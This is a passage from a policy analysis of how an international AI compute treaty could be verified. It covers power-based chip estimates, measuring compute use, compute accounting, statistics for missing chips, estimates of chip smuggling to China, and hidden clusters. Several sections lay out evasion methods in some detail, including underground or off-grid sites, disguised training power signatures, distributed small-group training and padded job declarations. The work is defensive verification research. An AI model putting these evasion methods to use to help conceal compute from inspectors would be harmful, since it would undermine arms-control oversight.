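Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 25 megawatts, that is a range of about 18 to 35. Its cooling model's estimates have been closer so far, at 77 to 118 per cent of the available reference values. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit those values, so errors at new sites may be larger. It once misidentified the type of cooling at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips.

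When an estimate is a product of several numbers with independent errors, the relative errors add as squares:

relative error = √(a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> + c<sup>2</sup>)

Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 26 per cent. If the capacity per megawatt is uncertain by another 15 per cent and the share of chips in working order by 3 per cent, the combined error for one facility is about 30 per cent. Almost all of that error comes from the first two uncertainties, so better information about broken chips would hardly reduce it.

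If all these errors were independent across the invented state's 40 equal facilities, the error in the national total would shrink to about 5 per cent, or 48,000 H100-equivalents. But a wrong figure for capacity per megawatt would shift every facility's estimate in the same direction, making the error in the total about 16 per cent, or 156,000 H100-equivalents.

Such shared differences arise even within one organisation's work. Multiplying Epoch AI's 1.74 by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives a total power of 2.1 to 2.4 times the chips' rated power, but Epoch AI uses 2.5 in a separate estimate of the power that all AI chips need. For the same number of megawatts, a multiplier of 2.5 implies 3 to 16 per cent fewer chips at every site.

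By the 3.3σ rule, the smallest shortfall these power estimates could reliably reveal is about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 500,000 once the shared error is included. The estimates are too imprecise to reveal a diversion of 16,000, but they could show that a facility declared at 25,000 H100-equivalents has the power and cooling for 100,000.

### Why the treaty should fix the conversion table

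Governments and markets already use incompatible units. American export rules use TPP, while Li and colleagues report that China's official statistics express the capacity of all processors as their peak speed with 32-bit numbers. The American exchange operator CME plans a contract based on one hour of an H100's 16-bit capacity. If the treaty didn't specify a unit, each state could pick the one that made its own total look smallest and later blame any discrepancy on the conversion.

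A table in the treaty's text would define what counts as one chip and give a score for every chip model. The parties would argue about the scores once, before anyone knew which scores would help a state accused of cheating. After that, two inspectors with the same list of chips would get the same total. The scores might still be poor measures of what the chips can do, but the conversion would no longer add uncertainty to the count.

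One option is to combine speed and memory in a single score, but the result depends on how each is scaled. Li and colleagues describe a unit proposed by Kohlenberg that gives calculating speed a weight of 50 per cent and memory bandwidth 20 per cent. The formula adds TFLOP per second to gigabytes per second without converting them to a common scale, so bandwidth supplies 56 per cent of an H100's score despite its lower weight. Separate limits on speed and memory, as in the MIRI draft, are easier to understand and harder to manipulate.

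Another option is to score chips by measured performance. Li and colleagues compared scores calibrated on real hardware with scores calculated from data sheets. The two differed by 74 per cent for AMD's MI300X and, in the opposite direction, by 31 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Li and colleagues work for a company developing its own measured unit, and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated scores from the data sheets. Even so, gaps this large suggest that data sheets don't reliably predict real performance. But a state could make its chips perform badly in a test, so published peak speeds seem safer for a treaty, provided inspectors confirm them on sample chips.

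New chip designs would make any fixed conversion table less accurate. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more specialised chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, because AI agents' tasks differ widely in how much calculation they need for each unit of memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted only 8-bit speed would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents. The average Google TPU chip shipped by Broadcom also became about a fifth more powerful between the second and third quarters of 2026, as shipments rose by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in total computing power.

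The H100 will eventually be obsolete, but replacing it as the unit is simple. Li and colleagues prove that changing the reference chip leaves the ratios between chips' scores the same, as long as every score changes by the same factor. The treaty's limits would have to change by that factor too.

Adding new chips is harder, because a state may benefit from delay. In the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. Either could block a high score for its own new chip. The treaty could prevent this by scoring an unlisted chip at its highest TPP in any format, with its memory counted separately, until the parties agree on a score. This provisional score would usually be less favourable, so the manufacturer's government would have a reason to supply the specifications quickly.

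## Estimating the compute actually used

Multiplying a facility's capacity by time gives only an upper limit on the compute its chips used. For the invented state, that limit is about 3.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year. A treaty that limits use therefore needs either a measurement of actual use or a declaration of it that inspectors can check.

The calculation adds two factors to the one for capacity:

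compute used = sum over chip models of (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × active time)

Active time is the time the chips spend running jobs. If a verifier uses the whole year instead, the utilisation figure has to include the idle hours.

At 40 per cent utilisation over a full year, the invented state's 1,000,000 chips carry out about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. If the true figure is 45 per cent, they carry out 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> more, enough for about sixteen training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Adding 125,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation would increase the total by the same amount. Misjudging utilisation by five percentage points would therefore cause a larger error than losing track of 100,000 chips. To keep the error below a single 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, inspectors would need to know the average utilisation to within about 0.3 percentage points.

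A verifier who applies the same assumed utilisation to each of the 40 facilities makes the same mistake at all of them, so a five-point error at each facility remains a five-point error in the national average. If the errors were independent, the error in the average would be only about 0.8 points, or 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### What utilisation operators reach

Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, hardware and software, and describe about 50 per cent as common for training. Their evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, and newer chips and shorter number formats may have changed the typical figure. A more recent test in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives an idea of the practical maximum. An Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, reached 247 TFLOP per second out of a peak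 of 312, or 79 per cent, on 16-bit matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI.

Utilisation varies much more when chips serve users. When an H100 generates an answer for a single user, it does only about one operation for each byte it reads from memory, which limits it to about 3.35 TFLOP per second, or 0.3 per cent of its 16-bit peak. If it generates answers for 100 users at once, it reads each weight once for all of them, and utilisation can rise to about 34 per cent. Utilisation therefore depends on how many people are using the service, which changes from hour to hour, so no single assumed value would suit a facility that mostly serves users.

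During training, chips repeat some calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Engineers therefore distinguish hardware FLOP, which include the repeats, from model FLOP, which leave them out. A treaty has to specify which it limits, because estimates based on power draw or chip counters include the repeats, while those based on the size of the model and its training data do not.

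### Ways to measure use

| Method | What it records | Main weakness | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Electricity drawn | Energy per operation varies | The meter and its wiring |
| Counters on the chip | Operations, clock cycles or memory traffic | The operator may tamper with them | The chip and its firmware |
| Job records | Jobs and chip-hours for each customer | The operator may omit or invent entries | The operator |
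| Network taps | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving | They don't count operations | The taps, and the guarding of the site |
| Re-running samples | Whether a job gives the declared result | It covers only declared jobs | The computers that repeat the work |

**Power meters.** Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to work backwards from electricity to compute. The power a chip draws is:

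P = r × F + P<sub>0</sub>

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P<sub>0</sub> is the power used for everything else. The operator can change r, because it depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same amount of electricity can therefore run a few operations that use a lot of energy each or many that use little.

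Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. They assumed a perfect meter and a verifier who could confirm the declared work and its number format. Even then, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because capacity is measured in the declared format and hidden work can use a faster one. Real operators may be unable to reach this worst case, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity without raising total energy use.

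A verifier who re-ran the declared work to learn its energy use could lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34. This works only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready for use. With further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059. Across the invented state's whole capacity, that would still be 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year, or almost nineteen runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This figure may be too low, because Kimpson and colleagues tested only one model of chip and have not worked out a limit for a whole facility.

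Power draw is better evidence of the kind of work than of the amount. A large training run repeats the same step over and over, which gives its power draw a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to track this rhythm with a meter for the whole facility. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight disguises defeated it in short observations, and over a full day it still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest version of that disguise. In small-scale training, the same disguise increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

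Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 to detect hidden training. The monitor was built using only recordings of permitted work, yet it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making those recordings, the monitor may later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong.

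Counters built into a chip could give the most direct measure of compute used, because they record activity as it happens. But the operator controls both the chip and the software that reads the counters. Kimpson and colleagues point out that reliable readings would require tamper-resistant circuits and trustworthy monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips would withstand attacks by a state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

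Genuine readings can also mislead. Kimpson cites a study that used on-chip readings to tell training from inference with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. The detection rate fell to 43 per cent against one form of disguised training.

**Job records.** Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge by the chip-hour. For export enforcement, Avellar proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute with the formula at the start of this section, compare it with the chip-hours they billed, and report to BIS twice a year. A customer could stay under a limit by dividing its work among several companies, so the companies would probably also have to share information with one another.

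Billing records are a good source for chip-hours but not for utilisation, because a customer pays the same for an hour at 5 per cent utilisation as for an hour at 50 per cent. A treaty verifier would also have to consider that a government could order its cloud companies to falsify the job records and the bills together.

China shows that regular national reporting is possible. According to Li and colleagues, operators there report their computing capacity every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and network traffic meters. But the reports cover capacity, not use, and the inspectors work for the same state as the operators' regulators.

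**Network taps.** A tap copies the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing one on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the contents. The verifier keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that match the hashes from that hour, so it can't rewrite its records in the meantime.

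Each side has reason to fear the other's equipment, since a tap could be used to spy. In this design, a simple glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Neither side then has to trust a processor the other made, but they still need guards and inspections to ensure that no hidden cable or radio link bypasses the tap.

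A verifier can calculate the number of operations from the recorded work, although a tap doesn't count them. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per token for each weight the model uses. For example, if the records show that a model with 100 billion weights processed 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, the chips must have carried out about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Training is harder to observe this way, because a run can continue for months with little traffic to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues intend their taps to stop the results of a hidden run from leaving the building unrecorded, but acknowledge that the taps would not directly prevent the run. Taps on the links between chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues say that capturing all of that traffic would require redesigning the networking hardware. Nobody has yet deployed either system, though Cankaya and colleagues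 expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

**Re-running samples.** Hashes prove that an operator hasn't altered its records, but the records could have been false from the beginning. A verifier can check them by repeating some of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so the verifier can pick two consecutive copies at random and check that training the first with the declared data and code produces the second. For a service with users, the verifier can re-run a random selection of requests.

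The sampling mathematics is the same as for inspecting chips. By the rule of three, if 3,000 random samples all match the declared result, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the declared work is false. If each sample represents an equal amount of compute, 0.1 per cent is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the invented state, or about an eighth of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run. Sampling is far more precise than power metering, but it would miss any jobs the operator ran without declaring them.

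Repeating a calculation may not reproduce an honest operator's results, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, that exact repetition is possible if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled at once.

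The verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the work without learning the operator's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that the verifier supplies and operates, while the inspected state controls what information leaves it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could make this cluster unnecessary by letting the operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the model. Generating these proofs is still slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, when the pass itself would normally take less than a second.

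### Compute accounting

Since each of these methods leaves gaps, Baker and colleagues combine several of them in what they call compute accounting, which resembles the chip balance but tracks work instead of chips. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips in a cluster did in total, checks the jobs that the operator declared, and subtracts their compute from the total. If a large amount is left over, the operator may have run undeclared jobs.

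In the simplest version, the verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, perhaps with electricity meters on each server, and compares them with:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose an average facility in the invented state keeps its 25,000 chips active for 30 days, which gives 18 million chip-hours. An H100 at its peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would carry out 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour, or 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> at 40 per cent utilisation. At that utilisation, declared jobs totalling 2.33 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would account for 16.2 million chip-hours. In the remaining 1.8 million, the chips could have carried out another 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is more than twice the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty but less than 3 per cent of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run.

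The same remainder could arise without any hidden jobs. If the operator's chips ran at 36 per cent utilisation all month, it would declare the same 2.33 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and leave the same 1.8 million chip-hours unexplained.

Assuming a lower utilisation would prevent this false alarm, but it would also let a cheater hide work. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator secretly reaches 44 per cent, the operator can finish declared work that should take 18 million chip-hours in 16.4 million and use the other 1.6 million for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier assume a high but achievable figure. Operators who fell short could get technical help to make their work more efficient, possibly with compensation.

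They describe two other versions. In one, the verifier estimates the number of operations from power draw and other measurements. The later A100 results, to which Baker contributed, suggest that power draw alone is much too imprecise for this. In the other, the verifier checks whether the pattern of power use or data traffic over time matches the declared jobs. Kimpson's H200 experiment supports this approach, although it involved only one chip and a small model.

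How much unexplained work the parties can tolerate depends on whether a state can train one model across many sites. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 32 per cent of an average facility's annual chip-hours but only 0.8 per cent of the state's. If a run had to fit into one facility, the state would need to account for only about 70 per cent of each facility's chip-hours. If it could spread the run over all 40 facilities, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent. For a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run, it would have to account for 99.7 per cent even if the run had to fit into one facility.

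Such precision does not seem achievable yet. Baker and colleagues think that monitoring chips from the outside suits agreements in which a small undeclared share is not a major concern. They expect this to be truer early in an agreement, before better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires.

A cheating operator could also hide jobs by overstating how much compute its declared work used. It might count the same job twice, or declare a wastefully designed job and skip the needless calculations. Re-running a sample would not necessarily expose either trick, because the declared job would still give the declared result. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for near-duplicates, examining the code for calculations that serve no purpose, and checking whether a model performs as well as expected for its declared training compute. They consider needless calculations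 the hardest of these problems to address.

### Whether totals are too coarse

Cankaya doubts that it is worth building verification around totals. Cankaya expects that knowing a model's exact training FLOP, or how a country divided its compute between training and inference, would not be enough to reveal covert development or deployment. The proposed alternative is to keep evidence that identifies every forward pass, the one calculation that turns a model's input into an output. The taps would record hashes of everything, and inspectors would examine only random samples.

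Cankaya mostly has in mind rules about what models are like and how people use them. Developers would have to build models that reason in text people can monitor, register those models during training, and get approval before deploying them. The rules would also forbid some uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya's objection is convincing for rules like these. A model uses about the same number of operations to write a fraudulent email as an honest one of the same length, so measuring compute would not distinguish them.

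It is less convincing for agreements that limit only quantity. Baker and colleagues point out that to verify a cap on the computing capacity a country may own, the verifier only has to make sure that there are no large undeclared clusters.

To check a cap on yearly use, a verifier needs to know the total compute used but not the contents of any job. If the invented state's cap were above 3.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the verifier could confirm compliance from the state's capacity alone. If the cap were 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the state would have to keep average utilisation below about 63 per cent. Utilisation of 50 per cent is common in training, but Kimpson and colleagues reached 79 per cent on an A100, so the verifier could not assume compliance. It would have to do compute accounting and re-run some individual jobs to confirm the declared total.

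A limit on single training runs is the hardest to verify from totals alone, because the same total could come from one large run or many small ones. If inspectors could show that all training in the country used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they would know that no single run had exceeded a limit of that size. Otherwise, they would have to examine jobs individually.

Making some chips unsuitable for large training runs could reduce the number of jobs inspectors have to examine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. If 900,000 of the invented state's chips were in such groups, inspectors could concentrate on the other 100,000.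 At 40 per cent utilisation, those could still complete twelve runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, so inspectors would need detailed records of their jobs. They would need to know how many operations each job took and which run it belonged to, but not what the model was for.

Recording more than a quantity limit requires could still be worthwhile, because the parties might later want rules about what models can do, especially if better algorithms made the compute limit less useful. Cankaya's system would let inspectors re-examine old records with new software if the operator had kept the data. If the taps had never recorded the hashes, inspectors could not confirm what the chips had been doing before the rules changed.

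## Interpreting a missing chip

Suppose an inspector in the invented state asks to see a chip from the register and the operator can't produce it. If American export controls cover the chip, somebody may have committed an offence, and the serial number gives investigators a place to start. A treaty verifier would care less about that chip than about how many others are missing. One missing chip in 1,000,000 is trivial, but finding that a chip in a small random sample is missing could mean that thousands are.

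### A lead and a data point

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) lists three things investigators need before they can act on a suspected smuggling case: the exporter's identity, the names of the people involved and the chips' serial numbers. Identifying a missing chip gives investigators its serial number, and the designer's sales records may then lead them to the first buyer.

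Grunewald and Fist describe a case, reported by the news site The Information, in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia and rented space in a data centre there, so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff inspected. Some weeks later the chips were moved to China. If investigators had noticed even one missing chip, they could have used the order to trace the rest.

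A missing chip gives an enforcement officer a lead, but a conviction requires much more evidence. US law allows criminal penalties only for exporters who wilfully break the rules. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew of the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. If the chip turns up in a repair shop, the officer ends the investigation and has lost only some time.

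How much a missing chip matters to a treaty verifier depends on the size of the sample. Each chip in a random sample of 143 represents about 7,000 of the invented state's chips. If one of the 143 is missing, the best estimate is that 7,000 are missing nationwide, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 360 to 33,000. The true number could be too small to matter, or it could be twice the 16,000 chips needed for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 180 days. If inspectors had instead checked every chip on the register and found one missing, they would count only that chip as missing.

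### Innocent losses

Most missing chips in a law-abiding state would have ordinary explanations, and different checks would turn up different ones.

| Cause | What inspectors find | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An empty slot, or a chip that doesn't respond | The dead chip |
| Repair | An empty slot | The repairer's receipt, and later the chip |
| Resale | An empty slot at the seller's site | The chip at the buyer's site |
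| Lost connection | No reply to pings, but a chip in the rack | A visit |
| Clerical error | A missing serial number and an unlisted chip nearby | A comparison of the two numbers |

Published failure rates suggest that breakdowns alone could account for thousands of missing chips. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of a training run on 16,384 H100s. That is about nine interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Some faults clear after a restart, so the share of chips that leave their racks for repair should be lower.

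If nine in 100 chips left each year and each was away for three weeks, about 0.5 per cent would be absent at any moment, or 5,000 chips in the invented state. The calculation is only illustrative, because Meta's figures come from a single run on one chip model and repair times vary. It also leaves out resales and clerical errors.

A cheating operator can give any of the innocent explanations for a missing chip, for example by reporting a diverted chip as broken. The treaty could make this excuse harder to use by requiring operators to keep broken chips until inspectors have checked their serial numbers. An operator who could not produce the chip would then have to explain its absence some other way.

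### How many missing chips should raise an alarm

A sample of 143 chips has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip if 16,000 are missing. But if 5,000 are missing for innocent reasons and inspectors treat any missing chip as a sign of diversion, they will wrongly suspect an honest state about half the time. They therefore have to raise an alarm only when the number of missing chips in the sample exceeds a threshold greater than one.

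To find that number, let q be the share of the stock that is missing. The chance of finding exactly i missing chips in a random sample of n is:

C(n, i) × q<sup>i</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>n − i</sup>

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i chips from n. The value of q is 0.005 if the state is honest and 0.021 if it has diverted a further 16,000 chips. Suppose the parties want at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion and at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The smallest plan that meets both requirements is to inspect 379 chips and raise an alarm if five or more are missing. An honest state would then trigger an alarm 4.3 per cent of the time. The common shortcut of treating the counts as normally distributed gives only 351 inspections, which is too few because the expected counts are so small.

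The plan assumes that innocent losses are independent of one another, that inspectors recognise every missing chip, and that they know the 0.5 per cent rate exactly. The table uses the same assumptions for smaller diversions.

| Chips diverted | Inspections if there are no innocent losses | Inspections if 0.5% are missing innocently |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 143 | 379 |
| 8,000 | 287 | about 1,180 |
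| 1,600 | 1,440 | about 19,000 |
| 160 | 14,400 | about 1.7 million |

Without innocent losses, halving the size of the diversion doubles the number of inspections needed. With innocent losses, it can quadruple the number, because inspectors have to measure a small difference between two rates.

As with false alarms, a larger sample doesn't help if the innocent rate itself is uncertain. If inspectors know it only to within 0.1 percentage points (one standard deviation), they can't reliably detect a diversion of fewer than about 2,900 chips, however many they inspect.

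An alarm under this plan can also be weak evidence of diversion. Finding exactly five missing chips among 379 is about three times as likely if the state has diverted 16,000 chips as if it is honest. Finding eight is more than 200 times as likely. If inspectors initially put the chance of a diversion this large at 5 per cent, finding five missing chips should raise it to about 14 per cent, which would justify more inspections but not an accusation.

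Inspectors can learn more by tracing the missing chips in the sample, which takes little work when there are only five or eight. Suppose they can explain nine in ten innocent losses and never accept a false explanation. The share of chips that are missing and unexplained in an honest country then falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent. Inspectors would need to check 235 chips instead of 379, and could raise an alarm at two unexplained losses.

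### When inspectors must trace every missing chip

A state that diverts 160 chips can complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in 180 days. The table lists 1.7 million inspections for this case, which is more than the number of chips in the state. The standard deviation of innocent losses between counts would be about 70 chips, almost half the number diverted. Even a complete count would have only about a 73 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, again assuming that inspectors know the rate of innocent losses exactly.

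Statistics can't solve this problem, so inspectors would have to make a complete inventory and find out what happened to the missing chips. To rule out a diversion of 160 chips, they could leave no more than 159 unexplained. If 5,000 chips had been lost innocently, inspectors would have to explain about 97 per cent of those losses.

At such a low threshold, a treaty verifier does much the same work as an export officer. Both check, one serial number at a time, who last had the chip, where it went and whether the paperwork is genuine. The export officer can follow the most promising leads and drop the rest, but the verifier has to account for nearly every missing chip, because any 160 left unexplained could be the violation.

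### Missed chips and smuggling to China

When a check finds a chip missing, someone at least has a reason to ask where it is, but if the check wrongly reports that the chip is in place, nobody looks for it. In written testimony to a US House committee, Allen described how smugglers had shown inspectors duplicated serial numbers. The 2,400 H100s in Malaysia would also have passed an inspection in the weeks before they left.

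If an export agency misses a shipment, it loses one case and may catch the same smugglers next time, but if a treaty verifier misses chips, its reported total is wrong and nothing in its results shows the error. The only way to estimate how many chips a system misses is to look for evidence outside that system, as researchers have done for smuggling to China.

In an early study, Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2023) suggested that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI company needs. They expected thousands to tens of thousands if Chinese buyers made a serious effort. They put a 50 per cent chance on smugglers moving more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

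Grunewald and Fist's later estimate for the same year is about 11 times as high, with a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They broke smuggling into factors, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each one sells in a year, and based a range for each factor on news reports. As a check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist warn that some of the listings are probably fake.

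Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways. On the export side, the researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, using a median guess that a quarter of smuggling is detected. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

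On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

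The two approaches roughly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence and the method for the Chinese side comes largely from Grunewald and Fist. The newsletter ChinaTalk has a third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but it also starts from their figure for 2024. All three estimates could therefore share the same mistakes.

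Two cases account for almost 90% of the publicly alleged total. In one, American prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of shipments to China, but it alleges that most of the servers were diverted there.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the remaining 50,000 among its allegations as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though its model allows that none of them reached China. A letter about the company from Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips can't respond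 to pings, and they may be awaiting either installation or shipment to China. A gap of 50,000 chips is a very good lead for export officers whatever the explanation, but a treaty verifier would have to know how many of those chips were really missing before reporting a total.

Public records show far fewer smuggled chips than these estimates. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That would be about 440 chips at the price the universities paid. Kondi considers the findings almost certainly too low, since they include only chips that the documents name.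 If Epoch AI's median is right, a verifier relying on such documents would see roughly one smuggled chip in a thousand.

### The same number under a treaty

A state that hid 660,000 H100-equivalents from treaty inspectors would have about 41 times the 16,000 chips in the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP example. Epoch AI's range runs from 18 to 100 times that number. American officials can regard export controls as partly successful even if smuggling supplies a third of China's compute, because the controls still make chips scarcer and more expensive, but a treaty that missed a third of a party's chips would have failed. If China declared only the other two-thirds and destroyed 90 per cent of them, it would keep 40 per cent of its original stock instead of 10 per cent.

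But a country might still declare smuggled chips under a treaty. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal within China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from their own government. The Chinese government could declare them without admitting to an offence under its own law. It might hesitate if the United States could use the declaration to prosecute the suppliers, so the parties would probably have to agree not to penalise anyone for chips declared at the start.

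Many of the chips would also be hard to use together. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest order another seller described was for 2,000. If the buyers are mostly separate companies running their own services, the state would have to seize or borrow their chips before it could start a secret training run on tens of thousands of them.

The estimates are too broad to check a declaration against. Declarations of 300,000 and 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents would both fall within Epoch AI's range, and the difference of 1.2 million is enough for 75 violations of 16,000 chips each. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling goes undetected. If investigators discover 80 per cent of it, the same evidence implies a total one-eighth as large as if they discover 10 per cent. Inspectors with access to Chinese data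 centres could count the chips directly, which Epoch AI's researchers could not do.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

Hidden chips are most dangerous when their owner can connect them. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 29 days, and a cluster of 10,000 could do it in just under ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a state might be able to hide a site of either size if it tried, though they think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult.

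A state has several ways to hide a site. It can generate its own electricity, which keeps the site out of utility records. It can cut the training network off from the internet or send the little outside traffic it needs through ordinary channels. It can also build underground to hide the computers from satellites. Seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from the cooling equipment, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

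The finding that satellites often miss sites of fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of public data, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the public record has large gaps even for companies that aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

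A state could also avoid building a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. Four such sites would together have more than the 16,000 chips in the example, but each would need only about 5 megawatts, half the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a more extreme version, in which a state spreads its chips across thousands of small groups. Each group trains on a different part of the data and exchanges results with the others over the internet. The original MIRI draft already banned owners from pooling unregistered groups this way, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

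To see how well this would work, a MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. The results led MIRI to add the limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory per unregistered group. With a limit on speed alone, a group could contain 50 of Nvidia's older A100s, but each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so only 16 fit within the memory limit. MIRI calculates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the state to use five times as many groups.

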